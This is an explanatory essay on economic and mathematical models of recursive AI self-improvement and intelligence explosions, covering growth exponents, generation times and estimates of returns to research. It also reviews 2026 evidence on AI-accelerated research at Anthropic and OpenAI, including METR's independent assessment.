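With an exponent above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the growth is singular. Small differences around 1 have large effects. At 0.9, ten doublings take about 14 years, and the percentage growth rate keeps falling. At 1.1, they take seven and a half years, and *A* becomes infinite after about 15. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, measurements of intelligence are rough, so an estimate near 1 would be little help in predicting what happens next.

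Loop gain and the exponent are easy to confuse because both have a threshold at 1. A loop gain above 1 means that the increments get larger. An exponent above 1 means that the percentage growth rate gets larger, which is a stricter condition. A process can therefore keep a loop gain above 1 for as long as it lasts and never explode. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, *A* can go from 1 to 4, 9 and 16 in equal periods. Its increments rise from 3 to 5 to 7, while its percentage growth falls from 300% to 125% to 78%.

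### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The exponent is easier to discuss once we know what it consists of. The economist Charles Jones supplied the usual breakdown in 1995:

*Rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)*

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each one. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only 62 percent. The exponent *β*, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, doubling *A* cuts its percentage growth rate by 29 percent.

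With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is always below 1. Technology can then grow forever, but always slower than exponentially. Jones suggested that exponential growth had come from an exponentially growing population, which better technology had made possible. Kremer used the same link from technology to population, which weakened when richer families began having fewer children.

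Recent models of AI restore the link by another route. They assume that AI can do research as well as people can, and take *A* to be its efficiency, meaning the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. If *C* is the computing power available, the research workforce is:

*L = C × A*

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

*Rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)*

If computing power stays fixed, growth runs away when 1 + *λ* − *β* is above 1, or equivalently when *λ* is greater than *β*.

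Suppose *λ* is 0.7. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies its output by about 1.62. If *β* is 0.5, the next percentage gain is about 1.41 times as hard to find. Output rises more than difficulty, so the next doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last. If *β* is 0.9, the next gain is 1.87 times as hard to find, and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before. Economists have only begun to estimate whether *λ* exceeds *β* for AI.

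(The letter *r* has two meanings in this field. Chan and colleagues use it for the "returns to research effort", which in this model is *λ* divided by *β*. The threshold is still 1, but the values differ. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, their *r* is 1.4 while the exponent in the growth equation is 1.2.)

Not everyone accepts that *λ* must be at most 1. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) argued that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive at science, because its parts could communicate far better than scientists do. This is plausible for some problems, but parts of the same machine can still waste processing time by pursuing the same bad idea.

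### Putting people into the same equation

Jones's equation can also describe human augmentation, if we allow a weaker link from technology back to research labour. Suppose raising *A* by 1 percent increases effective research labour by *s* percent. Growth then runs away if *λ* × *s* exceeds *β*. In the AI model, *s* is 1, because a program that becomes 1 percent more efficient supplies 1 percent more labour on the same computers.

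For schooling, *s* is probably much smaller. Better knowledge can improve lessons, and better lessons can produce somewhat better researchers, but pupils still have to learn the material, and each becomes only one researcher. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, *s* would have to be above about 0.71 for growth to run away. A textbook that was 10 percent better would have to increase the research done by everyone who learned from it by more than 7 percent, which seems unlikely for most textbooks.

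On this description, people and machines have the same kind of feedback loop with different numbers. Yudkowsky's argument about the unchanging brain then amounts to saying that *s* has always been small for people. This doesn't refute his claim that the two differ in kind, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that claim.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule. It represents each feedback loop as a chain of links, where a link's strength is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, and growth accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

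Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8 percent more capable, and a 1 percent increase in AI capability speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.5 percent. The strength of this loop is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If existing algorithms also directly help find new ones, with a strength of 0.3, the total feedback strength is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential. The loop through AI would have to strengthen from 0.4 to more than 0.7 for the total to exceed 1.

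The strengths of the links multiply together, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

### Why rounds of fixed length never reach infinity

The equations so far assume that an improvement starts helping at once. In practice, a company has to finish a new system before the system can do any research. Ord compares this delay to the one in the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl gets louder in steps too short to notice. The steps in AI development may last months or years, and Ord shows that this changes what kind of growth is possible.

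When the exponent in the equation is 2, *k* is 1 and *A* starts at 1, continuous growth makes *A* infinite after one year. If each improvement instead arrives all at once at the end of a year, and the amount is still *A* squared, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is super-exponential, but *A* is finite every year because it has increased by a finite amount a finite number of times. The same is true under any other rule for the size of the gains, as long as each gain is finite.

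So if generation time is fixed, singular growth is impossible, however large the gains. Growth can still be super-exponential. Ord thinks this combination, which needs an unusual formula in the continuous models, is what we should expect by default once generation time is in the picture. (One such formula, which Kurzweil also favoured, makes the rate of change proportional to *A* × log *A*.)

The result also applies to people. The three engineers who predicted an infinite human population for November 2026 used a continuous curve. Since people can't have children until they are several years old, no birth rate could have made the prediction come true.

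Ord finds that singular growth has two requirements. Generation times must shrink quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up to an unlimited total. The improvements can be quite small if the rounds shorten fast enough. Adding the same amount each time is sufficient, and so is adding 1, then ½, then ⅓, because that sum also grows without limit.

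Growth can't reach a singularity if rounds of improvement shorten too slowly, however large the gain in each round. For example, if rounds last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length is unlimited. People who track AI progress often use doubling time, which combines the size of each gain with the time it takes. Doubling time can fall towards zero while rounds stay the same length, if the gains keep getting larger. A falling doubling time is therefore a sign of super-exponential growth but not of a singularity.

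### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, considered shrinking rounds in 1985. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in half a year, and so on:

*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years*

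After four years, computers would be infinitely fast. This example meets both of Ord's requirements, because each round takes half as long as the last and doubles the speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the improvement doesn't have to be exponential for this to happen. If the researchers in round *n* are *n*² times as fast as the first ones, the rounds take 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on of the first round's time, and their total is still finite. If the researchers are only *n* times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

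Solomonoff's own calculation started from the cost of computing, which halved about every four years. He assumed that progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, so the cost would halve every two years when there were as many artificial ones as human ones. The time to reach infinity depended on spending. If people spent enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines matching the whole human profession, it would take less than five years. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22.

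Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinities. He wrote that they usually show where an equation stops being valid, and he thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. But he thought it very likely that the artificial community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, which he reckoned might give people a century's worth of inventions to absorb in one year.

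His model leaves out duplicated effort and the fact that ideas get harder to find. In practice, each doubling of chip performance has needed more researchers than the last. The model also leaves out the time needed to build a chip factory. If the researchers think twice as fast but construction still takes a year, the rounds of 2, 1 and ½ years can't keep shrinking.

### What happens when rounds stop getting shorter

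Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A person or machine has to run an experiment or train a system, and each of these takes some minimum time.

A hypothetical AI project takes a year to complete its first round. Every round makes its system 20 percent more capable and takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If this could continue without limit, the project would complete infinitely many rounds in ten years. But if no round can take less than a month, the project reaches this floor after about nine years, when its system is about 80 times as capable as at the start. From then on, the system's capability grows 20 percent a month, or almost ninefold a year. That is far faster than the first year's 20 percent, but the growth rate no longer rises.

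Once cycle time reaches a floor, growth becomes exponential if each round brings the same percentage gain, becomes linear if each round adds the same absolute amount, and stays super-exponential if the percentage gain keeps rising. Ord finds a constant percentage gain quite plausible. In his sketch of that case, capability grows exponentially at a human pace, speeds up as machines take over the work, grows exponentially again at a machine pace, and eventually levels off.

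The pace of machine improvement could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without otherwise changing the growth curve, companies would make a decade of progress every year. That would already meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

### How long the rounds take for people and for AI

Each round of upbringing and schooling takes a human generation, which better teaching can shorten only a little. Extra schooling, one of the main ways to make each round more effective, also makes it longer. Solomonoff noted that with machines, only the first education is expensive, because the rest are copies.

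People also have faster feedback loops. Engelbart expected his programmers to benefit from new tools within a year or so, and scientists can use a result as soon as they read it. These loops change the tools and knowledge people work with, but raising and educating a new generation still takes decades.

AI research also consists of several loops, and their lengths differ far more than people's do:

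| What improves | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|
| The scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools | Seconds |
| Pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data | Months |
| The supply of computer chips | Years |
| The basic technology for printing chips | Decades |

The slowest AI loop takes about as long as raising a child, so comparing a single AI loop with a single human one is misleading. Quoting only the fastest AI loop is equally misleading. Ord expects a model that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold to run out of useful changes soon, because the underlying model stays the same. If each change takes a minute and enables a further change one-fifth as large, the system gets nearly all the benefit within five minutes and then has to wait months for a better model.

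Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more, and call them the most significant slow process in AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that companies may be able to shorten these runs, since better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient before. Companies can also repeatedly improve an existing model after its main training instead of starting again.

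These methods could make rounds much shorter, but only if companies use the savings for speed. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train the same model in half the time or a larger model in the same time, and competition often favours the larger model. The round then brings a bigger gain but takes just as long. By Ord's argument, this can sustain super-exponential growth but not singular growth.

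Even without a rising growth rate, an automated research workforce could grow much faster than the human one has. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, doubling about every ten and a half years. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, efficiency improvements at the current rate would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold in months or years.

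### What the equations leave out

Many of these models measure efficiency rather than intelligence, so the workforce in them grows without becoming cleverer. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that treating research labour as a single quantity leads to the odd conclusion that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

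Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Growth runs away only if both improve fast enough. If efficiency alone improves, the tasks that only people can do limit growth. If capability alone improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks and has unlimited computing power, so all the human researchers work on the other 10 percent. Amdahl's law would then limit research to ten times its former speed. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, which raises the limit to about 370 times with the value used in the paper. In this model, an explosion can happen without AI doing everything, as long as the share of work left to people keeps shrinking quickly enough. But the model covers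 only the work of thinking, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would stop progress first.

The simple equation also assumes a constant exponent, but real exponents probably change. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the work it is good at before progress slows. If code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Spurts are most likely where a machine can easily check the result, as with making a model run faster, and less likely for a new architecture, which someone has to train before knowing whether it works.

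The same paper raises the possibility of a narrow explosion, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. The research loop depends only on the ability to improve algorithms, so growth could accelerate inside AI companies while the rest of the economy hardly changed. Progress on algorithms might eventually spread to other tasks, though.

Holding computing power constant leaves out reinvestment, which could strengthen the loop. Better AI earns money, which its owners can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens within AI companies. This loop is slower than the software loop, and it resembles the way educated workers pay taxes that fund the next generation's schools.

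Extending a curve of past growth cannot settle whether growth will run away. Suppose a system's capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. That pattern is super-exponential, and in many models it would mark the start of singular growth. But if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite. The percentages would also depend on the scale used to measure capability. Ord suggests asking AI companies to report how long their training rounds take, which can at least be measured directly.

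## Whether research gets harder faster than researchers get better

In the growth models, AI research keeps accelerating only if better AI adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists have measured, in several fields, how much research each improvement takes, and have recently begun to do the same for AI. Their results also matter for education, because schools and universities train the people who have to solve the harder problems.

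### Falling research productivity

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists made the best-known measurement of research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the yearly percentage growth in some output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working to increase it, which they calculated by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage. If a hundred researchers once produced growth of 10 percent a year and the same growth now takes two hundred, research productivity has halved.

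Bloom and his colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued from 1971 to 2014, but Thorstad points out that the industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Chip companies kept up the pace only by increasing their research effort by about 7 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

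Thorstad adds examples from medicine and farming. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Stricter safety testing probably explains part of the decline in drugs, but it can't explain the falling returns to chip research.

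The Moore's law figures are less discouraging for an intelligence explosion than they look. Chips doubled more than 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, that number would have grown much faster than the amount of research needed. Faster chips don't produce more engineers, but if a program does the research, faster chips or better code let it do more. The decline shows that ideas get harder to find, but not that they get harder faster than AI would get better at finding them.

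### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) suggested in 2009 that success makes research harder, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. He called this the burden of knowledge. People can respond by studying for longer or specializing more narrowly, and narrow specialists then need larger teams. Jones found in records of American inventors that, over time, they were older at their first patent, changed fields less often and worked with more colleagues.

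Human education leads to discoveries that later students must learn, and on the whole the time needed to reach the frontier of research has therefore grown. Not every discovery adds to that time, since a good theory can replace many separate facts, and a student today can learn calculus in far less time than it took to invent.

Longer training can't explain most of the fall in research productivity. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 works 35 years instead of 40, which reduces her output by about an eighth. Research productivity has fallen eighteen-fold, so the rest of the decline must come from narrower expertise, the time spent coordinating larger teams, or the difficulty of the problems.

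AI systems seem to avoid much of this burden because they can be copied, and one model can cover many fields. Training does get more expensive, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. But the cost of training a model doesn't rise with the number of copies.

Thorstad accepts that machines are better at handling large amounts of knowledge, but he thinks this removes only one cause of the decline. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy fish are caught first and are still gone when a different angler takes over.

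*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples up to a certain height. A thousand copies would strip the lower branches sooner, but reaching the rest takes a taller robot. Copying an agent therefore avoids the need to educate each new researcher, but it doesn't make harder ideas easier to find.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

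Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that intelligence could grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. One is that new ideas get harder to find. He argues that even a small rise in difficulty becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but the gains also compound. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip became 18 times harder over a period in which that number grew about three million-fold.

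He also thinks that such unusual growth needs unusually strong evidence. That is reasonable for one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Chan and colleagues define an explosion as years of advances in months, which requires much less evidence. Anyone persuaded by Kremer's or Hanson's history of accelerating growth would also find an explosion less surprising.

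Thorstad's next reason is **bottlenecks**. A program can't run faster than its slowest part allows, and better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations that nobody can speed up a thousandfold overnight. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. AI seems unlikely to do so for tasks such as building a power station.

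Physical limits would eventually stop growth even without bottlenecks. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, that densely packed circuits overheat, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Eth and Davidson avoid most of these problems by considering software alone, since better algorithms can get more out of existing chips. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

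The last reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. He adds that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

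This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale, since steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites defenders of an explosion to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and METR has since published one. Its time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Thorstad could still answer that completing longer tasks is not the same as being more intelligent.

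### Whether more intelligence means better design

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis, which ties design ability to intelligence, by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference between the two led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing's work led to the computer.

Thorstad makes two objections. First, the Turing example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about whether proportionality would hold for many rounds. Second, Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

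Chalmers had allowed for this, since his argument also works with "design ability" in place of "intelligence". Thorstad answers that the example then fails, because the machines Turing designed couldn't design anything, and Turing may have been enormously better at design than the average person rather than slightly better. He is right on both points, so the example gives the thesis almost no support.

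The charge of conflation is less damaging to the economic models because they deal directly with how much research an AI system can do. They still depend on evidence that AI is good at research in particular, but they don't require a general link between intelligence and design.

Thorstad also examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that each improvement would take little effort. Some of these reasons describe plausible but limited gains, such as training a system on the whole Library of Congress. Others, such as a single clever insight that produces superintelligence, are hopes without evidence.

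Bostrom argues that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, must have been falling. Thorstad correctly replies that the effort was not constant. But he concludes that recalcitrance was rising, which depends on what counts as a unit of improvement. Recalcitrance rose 18-fold if the unit is a doubling, but fell more than 100,000-fold if the unit is a transistor, because the number of transistors grew much faster than the effort. Thorstad's conclusion holds only if intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware.

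### Eth and Davidson's returns to software research

Eth and Davidson asked in 2025 what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. They argue that a company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on the returns to software research, which they call *r*: the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

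The table shows why 1 is the threshold. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the last, but efficiency gains also increase the number of automated researchers. For simplicity, the table leaves out duplicated effort.

| *r* | Researchers after cumulative research doubles | Time for the next doubling of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 41% longer than the last |
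| 1 | 2 times as many | The same |
| 2 | 4 times as many | Half as long |
| 4 | 16 times as many | One-eighth as long |

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improved in several areas of computer science with how fast the number of researchers grew. If efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, *r* is 2. Their estimates run from 1 to 4. They conclude that feedback would probably overcome diminishing returns, and that the first fully automated system might lead to far better ones within months.

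This *r* is the ratio, not the exponent in Ord's growth equation. If doubling the number of researchers raises output by 62 percent, a ratio of 4 corresponds to an exponent of only about 1.5. Using 4 as the exponent would give a much faster explosion than Eth and Davidson predict.

They think better algorithms could ease two obstacles: the shortage of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system. This is plausible, but the estimate itself still has a problem.

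However, computing power was growing quickly during the years they studied. Suppose the number of researchers doubles while computing power for experiments rises eightfold and efficiency rises fourfold. Counting only researchers gives an *r* of 2. But if people and chips contribute equally to research, total research input has risen fourfold and *r* is 1. In an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips, only the researchers' half of that input would grow, so progress would slow.

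AI experiments use many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Their estimates range from hardly at all to quite well, and Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

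### Other estimates of the same ratio

Other researchers have estimated *r* with different data. Erdil and colleagues (2024) used computer chess, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) used computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated it for both vision and language models. Tadepalli compares these estimates with his own from October 2026.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
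|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. These figures don't justify confidence either way, though they count against Thorstad's view that an explosion is clearly improbable.

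Tadepalli's calculation depends heavily on a few uncertain inputs. He is interested in the cost of running AI researchers, so he looks mainly at how fast the computing power needed for a given test score has fallen. One study of graduate-level science questions implies that models became about 3.2 times as efficient each year. He combines this with three estimates based on training to get about 2.5. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is just above 1.

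He also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough, and he estimates that speed from METR's time horizon. On his assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. This estimate seems generous, because it treats METR's software tasks as a guide to research in general, and work that takes a person a month may be hard for reasons other than its length.

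When Tadepalli varied all his inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 trials. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of the trials, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

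Davidson and colleagues get a more dramatic result by including more feedback loops. In their model, progress in one kind of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. When their simulation assumes that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Because the simulation assumes this automation, it shows only what might follow from it and is no evidence that it is near. By Ord's argument, growth also can't become infinite as long as each round takes a fixed minimum time.

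### Whether the loop was strong enough in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it existed in 2026, with people still doing much of the research. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

*Return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability*

They assume that efficiency and research input each triple every year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort, which works out to about 15 percent more effort for each point.

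They then estimate how much each point has sped up research in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, partly because people's work is only one input to research. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough.

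But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth about 19 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose".

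The threshold also depends on how fast software efficiency is improving, and they list widely differing estimates of that rate. The table varies only the rate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Main training stage, small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Main training stage, largest models | 18% |
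| 3 times | Main training stage | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 13% |
| 10 times | All of model development | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, the threshold drops below 9 percent and the conclusion reverses. Tadepalli's calculation is most sensitive to the same quantity, so better measurements of software efficiency would probably help more than another model.

The gap between small and large models may mean that new algorithms help mainly when companies train larger models. If so, part of the past progress depended on a growing supply of chips, and it might stall if the supply stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues mention another explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to large computers because they expected to have them. In that case, researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find different methods that work just as well.

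Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues put the shortfall at only about 1.8 times. He gives more weight to AI's performance on real research. According to OpenAI's internal data, its models reached 80 percent reliability without help only on research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, whereas METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview on coding tasks was three hours. Naam admits that the tasks aren't the same. A model that often needs help can still speed up a researcher a great deal, so poor reliability doesn't by itself show that the loop is weak.

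Much of the disagreement could come from one input, how much those 16 points raised research productivity. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop five to ten times too weak would mean that they had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that individual researchers at Anthropic plausibly gained more than twofold. If those figures are right, the loop is weaker than in Cunningham and colleagues' fourfold case, but not necessarily as weak as Naam thinks.

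Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he doubts this will become a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he expects each gain to be harder than the last. Eth and Davidson also assume that gains get harder, but they disagree with Naam about how much harder.

A self-improvement loop that would die out inside one company may still sustain itself across the industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows this with a model of several research organisations that share improvements. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of three companies leads to 0.4 units of further improvement there and 0.35 at each of the other two. A company working alone would see its gains fade, but across all three, each unit leads to 1.1 more, so the gains grow. The benefits of schooling that spread outside the family can add up in the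 same way.

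## What the automation of AI research had shown by late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the feedback loop depends heavily on how much AI has sped up research in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this speedup in 2026, and METR reported its findings from inside Anthropic in November. People still directed the research at both companies, so the figures describe a case between Engelbart's tools and Good's machine.

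### What the companies report about themselves

In "When AI builds itself", a June 2026 post, Anthropic claimed that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research, since an engineer may spend a day deciding what to build and then have Claude write it in ten minutes.

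Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of that code, people would still have written 1.6 times as much per day as was merged in the earlier period. Claude's share would then have grown because the total increased, not because people wrote less.

Kwa (2026) derived his estimate of a more than twofold gain for individual researchers from this figure, assuming that the code is as good as it was before 2025 and no wordier. For example, if a researcher's output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. If Claude's code is twice as wordy, the useful code has risen only fourfold and output by about 60 percent. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the result depends on assumptions that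 nobody has tested.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a figure closer to research itself, estimating that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" suggests more independence than Claude had, because people still supervise work in this category, which Anthropic labels AL4. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was partly rating its own work.

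OpenAI said in "Research acceleration" on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to step in. A system that needs this much help could be very useful, but it is not ready to run a laboratory on its own.

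Outsiders had reason to be wary of such figures. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. One problem was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then examined Anthropic much more closely. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

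In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

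Claims of this kind depend on the scale, as with the chess program's Elo rating. If points were easier to gain near the top of the index, the line would steepen even if progress had not sped up. But an uneven scale should affect every company's models, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, or its earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR's other ways of analysing Anthropic's data gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

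METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from expanding its training computing power faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

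Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls in October. Those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Even if the figure were accurate, the company as a whole might have sped up only 1.9 times. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if AI made about half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

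Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges this, along with disagreements among its own staff.

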